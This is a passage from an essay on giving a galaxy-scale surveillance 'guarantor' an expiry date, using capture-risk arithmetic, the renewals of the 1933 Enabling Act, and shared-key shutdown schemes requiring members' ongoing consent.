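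### Expiry dates

The first premise, that any society may close, also applies to the guarantor, which is a reason to give it an expiry date. Forethought's overseers might switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. The essay accepts that once the overseers are off, nothing would prevent a cruel society from causing immense suffering.

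A date that distant gives no protection against a guarantor that goes wrong early. Shorter terms would, but only if someone other than the guarantor controls renewal. If a guarantor has a 1 per cent chance of being captured each year, the risk is 18 per cent over a twenty-year term. Over five such terms that renew automatically, the risk is 63 per cent, the same as over a single hundred-year term. Shorter terms reduce the risk only if the members can notice a capture and refuse to renew.

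Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the parliament contained only Nazis and non-members who sat as the party's guests, and it renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

The guarantor would be safer if it stopped working unless its members kept renewing their support. They could pay for it a year at a time, or each hold part of a digital key without which its machines shut down. This would make a captured guarantor easier to stop, unless it had already found its own money or copied the key. But it would also let closed governments disable an honest guarantor by withholding their shares just when their own people were trying to leave. Requiring three of five shares would reduce both risks, as it does for intervention, but the members would have to remain independent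 of one another and of the guarantor.
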